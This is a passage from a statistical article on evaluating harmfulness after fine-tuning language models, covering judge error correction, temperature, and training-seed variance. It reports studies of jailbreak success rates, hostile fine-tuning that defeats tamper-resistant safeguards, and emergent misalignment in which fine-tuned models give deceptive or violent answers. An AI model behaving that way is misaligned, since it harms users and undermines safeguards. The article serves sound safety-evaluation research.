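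A likely reason for the wider spread is that fine-tuning moves prompts from "almost always refused" towards a 50% chance of being fulfilled. The variance of one answer is $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is again the chance that the model fulfils the prompt, and this is largest at 50%. Larsen's data fit this explanation, since within each model the prompts with higher compliance rates had less stable labels.

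If the model answers each prompt $K$ times and the evaluator averages the labels, Miller's variance formula becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat h)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is $x(1-x)$ for labels of 0 and 1. Only the answer part, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$, shrinks as $K$ grows. The prompt part, $\operatorname{Var}(x)$, shrinks only with more prompts.

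Miller works through a case in which $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean of $x$ is then $1/2$ and the mean of $x^2$ is $1/3$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\tfrac13-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac16$$

With one answer per prompt the two parts add up to $1/4$. With $K$ answers, the variance falls to this fraction of its original value:

$$\frac{\frac1{12}+\frac1{6K}}{\frac14}=\frac{1+2/K}{3}$$

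Sampling two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Safety-trained models refuse most harmful prompts nearly every time, so their chances of fulfilling them are not evenly spread. Suppose that model A2 from the invented example, which has a harmfulness rate of 8.0%, always fulfils 10 of the 300 prompts, fulfils another 70 on 20% of tries and always refuses the other 220. The expected number of harmful answers is $10+70\times0.2=24$, as in the table. The prompt and answer parts of the variance are then about equal, at 0.036 and 0.037.

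| Answers per prompt | Variance in Miller's example, relative to one answer | Half-width of A2's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.1 points |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 0.47 | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 0.37 | 2.2 points |
| unlimited | 0.33 | 2.2 points |

With five answers to each of 300 prompts, the half-width is 2.4 points. One answer to each of 1,500 different prompts from the same source would give 1.4 points. New prompts are therefore better when they are available, but good harmful prompts are scarce, while extra answers take only computing time. Answers to the same prompt form a cluster, so the evaluator should average them first and calculate the standard error from the 300 averages. Treating all 1,500 answers as independent would wrongly give 1.4 points.

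Repeated answers help much more if the question is only about the fixed list of 300 prompts, because the choice of prompts then adds no variance. In the hypothetical case, A2's number of harmful answers still varies between tests with a standard deviation of 3.3. A2 and B3 differ by three harmful answers, so randomness in the answers alone could easily reverse their order on a second test. With five answers per prompt, the standard deviation falls to the equivalent of 1.5 harmful answers out of 300.

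The evaluator should calculate a harmfulness rate by averaging the labels, not by taking the majority vote that Larsen uses to find each prompt's correct label. A majority vote over many answers would count the 70 prompts that A2 fulfils 20% of the time as refused. This would leave out the harmful answers to those prompts and lower A2's rate from 8.0% to 3.3%.

Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and scored each model on each prompt by the share of answers that were not refusals. Estimating a typical rate takes fewer answers, but they wanted to compare models prompt by prompt, which requires a good estimate for each prompt.

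### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Many evaluators set the temperature to 0 to remove randomness. According to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, greedy decoding is the dominant choice in research on attacks against language models. It makes results easier to repeat, but it doesn't make the estimate for the larger set of prompts more precise. In Miller's even-spread case, a temperature of 0 turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0. The part of the variance that comes from the answers falls to zero, but the part that comes from the prompts triples from $1/12$ to $1/4$. The total is the same as for one answer per prompt at normal temperature, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by collecting more answers to each prompt.

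The temperature can also change the rate. In Miller's second case, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between $1/3$ and 1, and lowering the temperature to 0 raises the average score from 67% to 75%. With harmful prompts, this shift will often make the model look safer. If greedy decoding always gives the likelier outcome, A2 refuses all 70 of its uncertain prompts, and its rate falls to 3.3%, the same as under the majority vote.

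In practice the effect of temperature is less predictable, since many tokens contribute to each answer. Fraser and colleagues found somewhat higher average harmfulness at 0.7 than at 0 for their fine-tuned Llama models and no clear difference for their Mistral models. Larsen found the lowest share of full compliance at 1.0, possibly because the answers became less coherent. A comparison of two methods at a temperature of 0 therefore may not hold for a chatbot that runs at 0.7. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, unless the study is about the low temperature itself. Someone who plans to deploy a model with greedy decoding should test it that way.

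### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and two numbers describe how often it avoids them. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels as harmful. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of harmless answers that it labels as harmless. With a true harmfulness rate of $h$, the judge correctly flags a share $q_1h$ of all answers and wrongly flags a share $(1-q_0)(1-h)$. The measured rate therefore has the expected value

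$$\mathbb{E}[\hat h]=q_1h+(1-q_0)(1-h)=(1-q_0)+(q_0+q_1-1)\,h$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. A true rate of 5% is then measured as $4.5\%+2.85\%=7.35\%$, and a true rate of 10% as $9\%+2.7\%=11.7\%$. Both measured rates are too high, and the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.35. The shrinkage factor is $q_0+q_1-1=0.87$, known as Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

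*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false alarms and misses cancel at only one true rate, $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, which is 23% for this judge. Below that, the measured rate is too high, and above it, too low. Fine-tuning studies that aim for safe models mostly have true rates below 23%, where false alarms distort the measured rate more than misses do because there are many more harmless answers to mislabel. If the judge in the invented example had these error rates, about 9 of the 12 A3 answers it labelled harmful would be false alarms.

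This error does not average out. With 300,000 prompts instead of 300, a true rate of 5% would still be measured as about 7.35%, and the confidence interval would be very narrow and exclude the true rate. More data reduces only the part of the judge's error that comes from inconsistency, where it labels an identical answer differently on another try. Kaplan found that this part is small compared with the model's own variability, so adding questions improves precision more than a better judge would. That finding applies to random noise and not to systematic error, which even a very consistent judge can have.

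Repeated answers can make false alarms more likely if the evaluator counts a prompt as fulfilled when any of its $K$ answers is judged harmful. If the judge has a specificity of 0.97, a model that refuses a prompt five times has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and a model that refuses 20 times has a 46% chance. Beyer and colleagues warn that this inflates the success rates of attacks that try many times, and they recommend checking the flagged answers by hand.

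### Correcting for the judge

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, one can solve the formula above for the true rate:

$$\hat h_{\text{corr}}=\frac{\hat h+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from medical testing. It corrects A2's 8.0% to $(0.08-0.03)/0.87=5.7\%$ and A3's 4.0% to 1.1%. A measured rate below 3% would give a negative estimate, which is set to zero.

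In practice, someone has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled by hand as well. The uncertainty of those estimates then enters the corrected rate. With $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful answers in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat h(1-\hat h)}{n}+(1-\hat h_{\text{corr}})^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat h_{\text{corr}}^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

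For A2, the half-width of the 95% interval is 3.1 points without correction. Dividing by $J$ raises it to 3.5 points even when $q_0$ and $q_1$ are known exactly, and estimating them from a calibration set of 100 harmless and 100 harmful answers raises it to 5.1 points. With this calibration set, the correction removes the bias but makes the interval about two thirds wider.

Almost all the extra width comes from the harmless answers, because their term is multiplied by 0.89 and the harmful answers' term by only 0.003. Splitting the same 200 labels into 180 harmless and 20 harmful answers gives a half-width of 4.5 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten answers of each kind first to find a good split. They also add one imaginary correct and one imaginary incorrect label to each kind, because a small calibration set may contain no judge mistakes, which would make the judge look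 perfect.

If a judge has the same error rates on two models, testing whether the models differ requires no correction. The false-alarm term $1-q_0$ is the same for both and cancels when their rates are subtracted, so the observed gap is the true gap times $J$. Dividing by $J$ to correct the gap scales its standard error by the same factor, which leaves the test result unchanged. Kaplan makes a similar argument for tests before and after fine-tuning, where a judge's biases cancel as long as they stay the same. The correction is still needed to estimate the size of the gap or either model's own rate.

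### When the judge favours one method

The argument about cancelling fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's. Suppose methods A and B both have a true harmfulness rate of 8%. A's model refuses in one sentence, while B's model repeats the request and then explains at length what is wrong with it. The judge sometimes mistakes the long refusals for help, so its specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.93 for B, with a sensitivity of 0.90 for both. The measured rates are then 10.0% and 13.6%. A looks 3.7 points safer only because its refusals are shorter, and a larger safety prompt set would make this false difference more statistically significant.

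Correcting both models with A's error rates gives the correct 8.0% for A but 12.2% for B, which widens the false gap from 3.7 to 4.2 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such a shared calibration always divides the mismatch by $J$, so it adds the most error when the judge is poor. In the paper's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one.

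Fiedler also tested this on exam questions with known answers, using two judge models to grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, $J$ was similar for both models' answers. In biology, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the comparison with shared calibration confidently ranked the wrong model higher. Grading biology answers is different from recognising harmful ones, and the study compares only two models. However, the judges had an easier task than most safety judges because each question had one correct answer.

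In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the answers in one dataset, and the share of harmful answers that a safety judge missed rose by up to 0.24. At a true rate of 10%, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.66 would lower the measured rate from 11.7% to 9.3%. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. These judges had to say which source was safer, which probably gives style more influence than labelling one answer at a time. Still, many safety datasets teach models to write apologies, so methods that use different safety data are likely to produce refusals in different styles.

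Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on about 5.3 million answers. The judges' attack success rates differed by up to 24%, depending on which model had written the answers. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, a situation close to that of a team comparing fine-tuning methods on one base model. At least one judge must have been wrong, though we cannot tell from the comparison which. A frontier would therefore look different depending on the judge used to draw it.

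Larsen's data show the same problem on a smaller scale. A Llama model and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the same 35,005 answers and agreed on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.62. The Llama judge found full compliance in 5.6% of the answers and Claude in 8.3%. Counting partial compliance as harmful too raises these rates to 13.0% and 19.6%. People also disagree. In Chang and colleagues' paper, two authors independently labelled 1,200 answers and reached a kappa of 0.65, so some apparent judge error is disagreement about what counts as a refusal.

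*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It compared four judges with human labels for answers that four models gave to harmful requests, with and without attacks. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did little better. For requests without an attack, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These figures understate accuracy on a normal safety test, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the many clear refusals that any judge gets right. The study is better evidence that accuracy depends on the model under test and that using several judges is a weak remedy. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant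 likewise found that juries of several models were more robust but remained sensitive to style.

A team can guard against judge errors that differ between methods by calibrating the judge separately for each one. Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ for every model and checking whether the difference between models is compatible with zero, but warns that a small sample will often pass this check by luck. The check also needs hand labels for every model, so a shared calibration set saves less work. Prediction-powered inference instead starts from the harmfulness rate in a hand-labelled sample of each model's answers and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's harmfulness rates on the sample and on the full set. If the judge is useless, the method gives its labels almost no weight and relies on the hand labels. In Fiedler's simulations, it performed better than the Rogan–Gladen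 estimator when the judge was poor. Lee and colleagues object that it can be biased if the hand-labelled answers are not typical of the rest, and prefer Rogan–Gladen for that reason. Their argument assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all answers with the same true label, and differences in style undermine that assumption.

Beyer and colleagues suggest a lighter check, in which people read about 100 answers for each new method. This sample is large enough to catch a judge that fails badly on one method, but too small to detect the mismatch in the example above. If the judge mislabels 3 of 100 harmless answers, the Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, which includes both A's 3% and B's 7%.

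At low harmfulness rates, reading every answer that the judge flagged is more efficient. In the invented example, that means reading 195 answers across all six models, and it removes all the false alarms. The harmful answers that the judge missed are much harder to find. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, A2's 276 unflagged answers would contain about two missed harmful answers, and reading 100 of the 276 would most likely turn up one or none.

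## How much safety changes when the same fine-tuning is repeated

Even with unlimited harmful prompts and a perfect judge, the team in the invented example would learn only the true harmfulness rate of its A2 checkpoint. To find out how much that rate varies between training runs, the team would have to train the model again with a new training seed.

### What a training seed changes

A training seed sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, including which ones share a batch and which come last. It can also control dropout, which ignores a random part of the adapter's input at every step so that the model doesn't depend on any single feature. Many recipes turn dropout off.

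The adapter's starting values matter because of the way LoRA, the most common adapter method, works. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns. Typical values of $r$ are 16 to 64, while $W$ has thousands of rows and columns. Training starts with zeros in $B$ and random numbers in $A$, so the product is zero and every seed begins with exactly the same model. The runs separate at the first step. Let $G$ be the gradient, the matrix that shows how the training error responds to each weight in $W$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Plain gradient descent then sets $B$ to $-\eta GA^\top$ and leaves $A$ alone, so the change to the weights is

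$$BA = -\eta\, G A^\top A$$

Multiplying by $A^\top A$ removes every part of $G$ outside the $r$ directions that the rows of $A$ span. The seed therefore decides which directions the first step can use. Later steps also adjust $A$, and different runs may converge towards similar models, but this is not guaranteed.

Studies that "vary the seed" differ in what they change. Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the examples in their safety training, while *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* changed both the order and the starting values of $A$. A study that varies only the order will probably find less spread than one that varies everything.

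Setting a seed doesn't control the small rounding differences between runs on a graphics processor. During training, these differences enter the weights and affect every later step. To test the effect, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their small base models twice more with the same seed, starting weights and data order. They gave all the copies the same safety training and compared which jailbreak prompts succeeded on each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, models from different pretraining runs with the same seed scored 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models that shared one pretraining run. Fixing the seed barely raised agreement, even between the two reruns, which used the same kind of hardware and scored 0.851.

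That experiment involved pretraining on 100 billion tokens, so tiny differences had far longer to grow than they would in a fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps. Even so, a reported seed doesn't guarantee that someone else can recreate the checkpoint.

### Five runs of the same fine-tuning

The most direct measurement for harmless fine-tuning data comes from Fraser and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, with five seeds for each of the four combinations of model and dataset. Each run made five passes (epochs) through the data, and they saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They tested the resulting 100 checkpoints at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

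The spread was widest for the Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs. Its harmfulness rate ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

Their plots show the lowest and highest of five runs, so readers have to estimate the standard deviation from the gap between them. If the rates follow a normal distribution, that gap averages 2.33 standard deviations, so a gap of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. The conversion factor depends on the number of runs.

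| Runs | Average gap between highest and lowest, in standard deviations | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.45–32 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.52–6.3 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.60–2.9 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.69–1.8 |

Bands that show the lowest and highest run get wider as researchers add runs, although the training is no noisier. Two papers' bands are comparable only if both used the same number of runs. The last column shows how poorly a few runs pin down the spread itself. For $R$ runs with a measured standard deviation of $s$, the interval for the true value $\sigma$ is

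$$s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\ \le\ \sigma\ \le\ s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. Five runs with a standard deviation of 3.9 points are compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 11.

The typical standard deviation in this study is probably smaller than 3.9 points, because Fraser and colleagues picked out the 73–82% case as the most extreme of 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch. If all 20 had the same standard deviation and were independent, the widest of the 20 gaps would span about four standard deviations, so a 9-point gap would mean a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points. The epochs of one run are not independent of each other, so the true value is presumably between 2.2 and 3.9 points.

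Part of the spread may also come from randomness in the answers, which vary even when the checkpoint doesn't, as Larsen showed. Fraser and colleagues discuss the extreme case, tests at a temperature of 0.7, where this randomness adds to the randomness in training. With a rate of 78% and 440 fixed prompts, random answers can contribute a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.78\times0.22/440}$, or 2.0 points. If the total standard deviation is 3.9 points, the seed contributes at least 3.3 points, because variances add. If the total is closer to 2.2 points, random answers could account for most of it.

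The study's main effect, a rise in harmfulness in all four combinations, is much larger than this noise, and no choice of seed would have hidden it. Among the open models, only the Llama model became safer, after one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions, and that gain disappeared with further training.

Smaller effects are less certain. For example, the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7, but the bands for the two temperatures overlapped heavily. Fraser and colleagues note that a researcher with only one run might have reached a different conclusion, depending on the seed. Many published comparisons of fine-tuning methods look for differences of about this size.

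When Fraser and colleagues repeated part of the work on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one run cost $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, whose examples are longer. They ran five seeds on Alpaca only, and the results varied a lot at both temperatures. These sums are small, but the cost grows quickly with larger models and several settings per method. They ask reviewers to consider whether single runs of five models are worth more than five runs of one model.

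### Does fine-tuning always lower safety?

Repeating a run with new seeds tests only whether a result holds for the same models, data and settings. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also varied these. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings for each, and tested them after every epoch on 1,840 harmful prompts. Safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then recovered. On average, only the 1-billion-parameter Llama model ended up more harmful than it started. The two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was quite harmful at first, became safer.

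This seems to contradict Fraser and colleagues, whose models stayed harmful or got worse with more epochs. The different judges may explain part of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, while Fraser and colleagues' judge checked whether the model fulfilled the request. A model can fulfil a request without writing anything that Llama Guard flags as harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both judges to the small Llama model trained on Alpaca, harmfulness fell from the first epoch to the fifth while fulfilment rose overall.

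The measured change in safety also depended on the test prompts. After training on school maths problems, the larger Llama model's harmfulness rate fell well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but rose above it on another set of prompts.

Some of the largest changes in measured harmfulness came from errors by the judge model, Llama Guard, rather than from changes in safety. Training on multiple-choice questions taught the Qwen models to reply with a single letter, even to harmful requests, and Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe. The most accurate 4-billion-parameter Qwen checkpoint from this training had a measured harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training. A team that repeated such a run with several seeds would see a large spread and might attribute it to the seed rather than to the judge's errors.

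The shaded bands in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' plots show the spread over LoRA settings, not over seeds. A developer can record and repeat these settings. A seed study keeps them fixed, so its error bar leaves out the variation that a second team would add by choosing other settings.

### The seed's share among 150 models

Fraser and colleagues started from one copy of each base model, so their results can't show how the seed compares with other sources of variation. Chang and colleagues' 150 models allow that comparison because they come from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two safety-training runs per pretrained model. The safety training had two stages: ordinary fine-tuning, which included the safety data, and then training that teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers.

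They then measured how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampling 20 answers per prompt. With about 64,000 answers per model, randomness in the answers adds at most 0.2 percentage points of noise to a model's average failure rate. Differences between two models fine-tuned from the same base model therefore come almost entirely from training order and uncontrolled rounding.

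| Source | Share of the variance in how often a model breaks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run within the same data | 32% | 16–59% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The seed's effect in points can be estimated from its share of the variance. Chang and colleagues report a standard error of 3.44 points when a single model is used to estimate the average for its pretraining dataset. This error combines the effects of the pretraining run and the safety-training seed, so its square, 11.8, is the sum of their variances. Splitting 11.8 in the ratio 32 to 19 gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 points for the pretraining run and 2.1 points for the seed. The figure for the seed is near the bottom of the range that fits Fraser and colleagues' data, which is plausible because Chang and colleagues changed only the order of examples and used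 no adapters with random starting values.

The errors are large enough to change rankings. Chang and colleagues compared every pair of pretraining datasets, first by the average of all six models per dataset and then by one model from each. The single models gave the opposite order in 23.4% of comparisons. Using three base models per dataset instead of one, with one safety-training run each, lowers the standard error from 3.44 to 1.99 points. Given the variances above, adding a second safety-training seed for each of the three would lower it only to about 1.8, while adding three more base models would lower it to 1.4.

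### Which prompts fail

Two models can have the same harmfulness rate and fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues therefore listed each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt and calculated the correlation between two models' lists. Because each rate comes from only 20 answers, noise lowers the correlation even between two identical models. They corrected for this with a formula from 1904,

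$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

in which $r$ is the measured correlation and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two lists, estimated by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that almost always break one model and also almost always break the other |
|---|---|---|
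| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Almost always" means at least nine times in ten. The first row compares two safety-training runs on one base model, which agree very closely. Part of the agreement in all three rows comes from the prompts, since nearly every model refuses the plainest requests and falls for the strongest tricks. When Chang and colleagues adjusted for the average difficulty of each request and trick in a subset of the prompts, the difference in agreement between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only the data grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

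A correlation of 0.984 is compatible with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between seeds. If one run fulfilled every prompt three percentage points more often than another, their correlation across prompts would still be 1. A new seed apparently changes how often a model fulfills the prompts but leaves their order of difficulty almost unchanged. This helps paired comparisons, because two runs on the same base model share most of the variation between prompts. However, adding prompts doesn't average out the seed's effect, because it shifts many prompts together.

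The ranking of attack methods is also more stable across safety-training seeds than across pretraining runs. When one jailbreak template was 10 to 20 points more successful than another on one model, the order reversed only 2.2% of the time on a model with a different safety-training seed, but 25.3% of the time on a model from another pretraining run with the same data.

Besides lacking domain fine-tuning, the study used only small models, of at most 1 billion parameters, because separate pretraining runs of larger models cost too much. The main judge also missed many refusals. It put the average compliance rate at 52.8%, and hand labels lowered this to 27.8%, so the spread between seeds in real compliance is probably below 2.1 points too. The correlations are more reliable. They look similar at 150 and 300 million parameters, and the difference between sharing a pretraining run and sharing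 only the data also appeared with other safety data and with human labels.

### When the worst run counts

Some developers try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning by a hostile user. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the published tests of two such defences five times each with different seeds. The published figures fell within the range of the reruns, but in most of the tests the worst run left the defended model close to the undefended one. For one defence, the original test code had kept the training data in a fixed order. Fixing the order again reproduced the published results, so changing the order was enough to change the results.

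Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), who presented the other defence in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, accepted the finding and traced it to a fault in a common data-loading tool, which had replaced the seeds they set with a default. Their test attacks had therefore reused example orders already used in the defence's own training. After fixing this, they saw the same variability under longer attacks and consistent resistance under shorter ones, and their paper now averages each attack over three seeds. However, an attacker who can try again will keep the most successful attempt, so the worst run is more informative than the average for a claim of tamper resistance. When repeating any fine-tuning run, it helps to check that the new seed really changed the order of the data before trusting a small spread.

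### Misalignment that appears under one seed only

Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also make a model give deceptive or violent answers to unrelated questions, a broader failure called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), whether this happens at all sometimes depends on the training seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models once on insecure code and once on secure code, then repeated both with a second seed. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They count a model as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Two models met this criterion with both seeds, and three more with only one.

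| Model | Loss of alignment, first seed | Loss of alignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant loss. A significance test on one run's answers accounts for randomness in the answers and perhaps in the prompts, but not for variation between training runs. Someone who trained Llama-3.1-70B with only the first seed would have reported no effect, while someone who used only the second would have reported a clear one.

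The labels "misaligned" and "not misaligned" make gradual differences between seeds look like reversals. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base lost 1.34 points with the first seed, which was not significant, while Qwen3-30B-Base lost 1.00 with the second, which was. The second seed also gave the larger loss in all five models. If each seed were equally likely to give the larger loss, the same seed would do so in all five models about once in 16 times, so this may be luck. The second seed may also have given every model the same, bad order of examples, in which case the five comparisons are not independent. Two seeds are too few to tell which explanation is right.

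The seed also affects early stopping, the remedy that Schreiber and Goldstein recommend. The last checkpoint with no significant misalignment was step 8 of 40 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with the first seed, when the model had learned 96.6% of the task, and step 12 with the second, when it had learned 75.1%. A team that chose step 24 after the first run and used it for the second would have ended up with a misaligned model, so early stopping has to rely on tests during each run. Early stopping was also less reliable with medical training data, where it avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

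### The skill score moves too

The training seed affects both skill and safety. The clearest figures come from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, in which the company Sophea AI fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Its researchers had spent weeks interpreting small differences between training datasets. They then trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and tested each version on the same 1,000 questions.

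| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation of the average score across runs is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The highest and lowest runs differ by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe that the researchers had measured. For example, training on the best-structured quarter of their reasoning examples, selected by a quality score, gave 69.5 points, while training on a random quarter gave 69.0. The researchers still trust only one difference in accuracy between recipes, a gap of 6.9 points based on 15 separately trained models.

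The researchers calculate that sampling 1,000 questions gives the score a confidence interval of about ±3.4 points, or a standard error of 1.7. Most papers that report an error bar for skill include only this sampling error. In this study, the variation between training runs was about two and a half times as large.

Two of the three scores are almost equal and the third is far lower, which doesn't look like a bell curve. The researchers suspect an occasional failure in about one run in three. If the average weighs its three subject areas equally, the drop in the logic score accounts for about 7 of the 7.5 points between seeds 42 and 43. The model from seed 43 also often left out the answer line that the prompt requested, so at least part of its deficit is probably a failure to follow instructions. One failure in three runs is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, and the Wilson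 interval for the rate is 6% to 79%. But if they do happen, a standard deviation describes the variation between runs badly, and a team with a single run can't tell whether that run was normal or failed.

Other properties of the same three models varied little: all of them reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Seed noise therefore depends on what is measured, and a figure from one benchmark doesn't carry over to another. The study covers one type of model, whose routing mechanism may amplify differences between runs, and its benchmark tests mathematics, common sense and logic in Greek. The 4.4-point figure is a reason to check for seed noise in medical, legal or financial fine-tuning, but not an estimate of its size there.

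### The invented example with seed noise

The invented team trained each of its six models once. To see what this could mean for the plot, suppose that each gap in harmfulness between neighbouring models is exactly right on average, and that someone trains both models again. The new gap varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds for one model. The chance that the two models swap places is then

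$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The value of $\sigma$ is uncertain. Both measurements come from models much more harmful than those in the example, with rates of about 78% in Fraser and colleagues' extreme case and 53% in Chang and colleagues' study. A model with a rate of 8% has less room to vary. If a new seed shifts the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by about the same amount at any rate, then $\sigma$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. At a rate of 8%, Chang and colleagues' 2.1 points would become 0.6, and Fraser and colleagues' 3.9 would become 1.7. This scaling is an assumption, so the last column of the table also gives the result for 3.9 points without scaling.

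| Gap in harmfulness | Neighbouring models | Chance of a swap, $\sigma=0.6$ | $\sigma=1.7$ | $\sigma=3.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | A1 and B2, A2 and B3 | 12% | 34% | 43% |
| 3 points | B3 and A3 | under 0.1% | 11% | 29% |
| 5 points | B1 and A1, B2 and A2 | under 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

These chances account for the training seed but not for the choice of prompts, randomness in the answers or the judge. The 1-point gaps between methods A and B at similar skill are unreliable even with the most favourable value.

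On the skill axis, neighbouring models differ by 0.5 to 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, repeating the fine-tuning would reverse each of these gaps in 40% to 47% of cases. B1 and A3, the most and least skilled models, differ by 6 points, and even they would swap places in about one repeat out of six.

Skill and safety may also be correlated across seeds. If a run that learns the domain less well also forgets less of its safety training, a new seed would move the point along the frontier and do little harm to a comparison of methods. If a bad run loses both skill and safety, it would move the point away from the frontier and make the method look worse than it is. Fraser and colleagues measured no skill scores, and the Greek study's six measures don't include refusals, so neither study can show which case is more common.

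## Testing whether two fine-tuning methods differ

At the middle setting of the invented example, A2 gave harmful answers to 24 of the 300 prompts and B2 to 39, a gap of 5 percentage points. The team first has to find out whether this gap is real. Even if it is, B2 scored 1.5 points higher on the exam, so the team would have to compare the methods at equal skill before concluding that A is better.

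### Comparing prompt by prompt

The simplest test treats the two rates as independent estimates, in which case their variances add:

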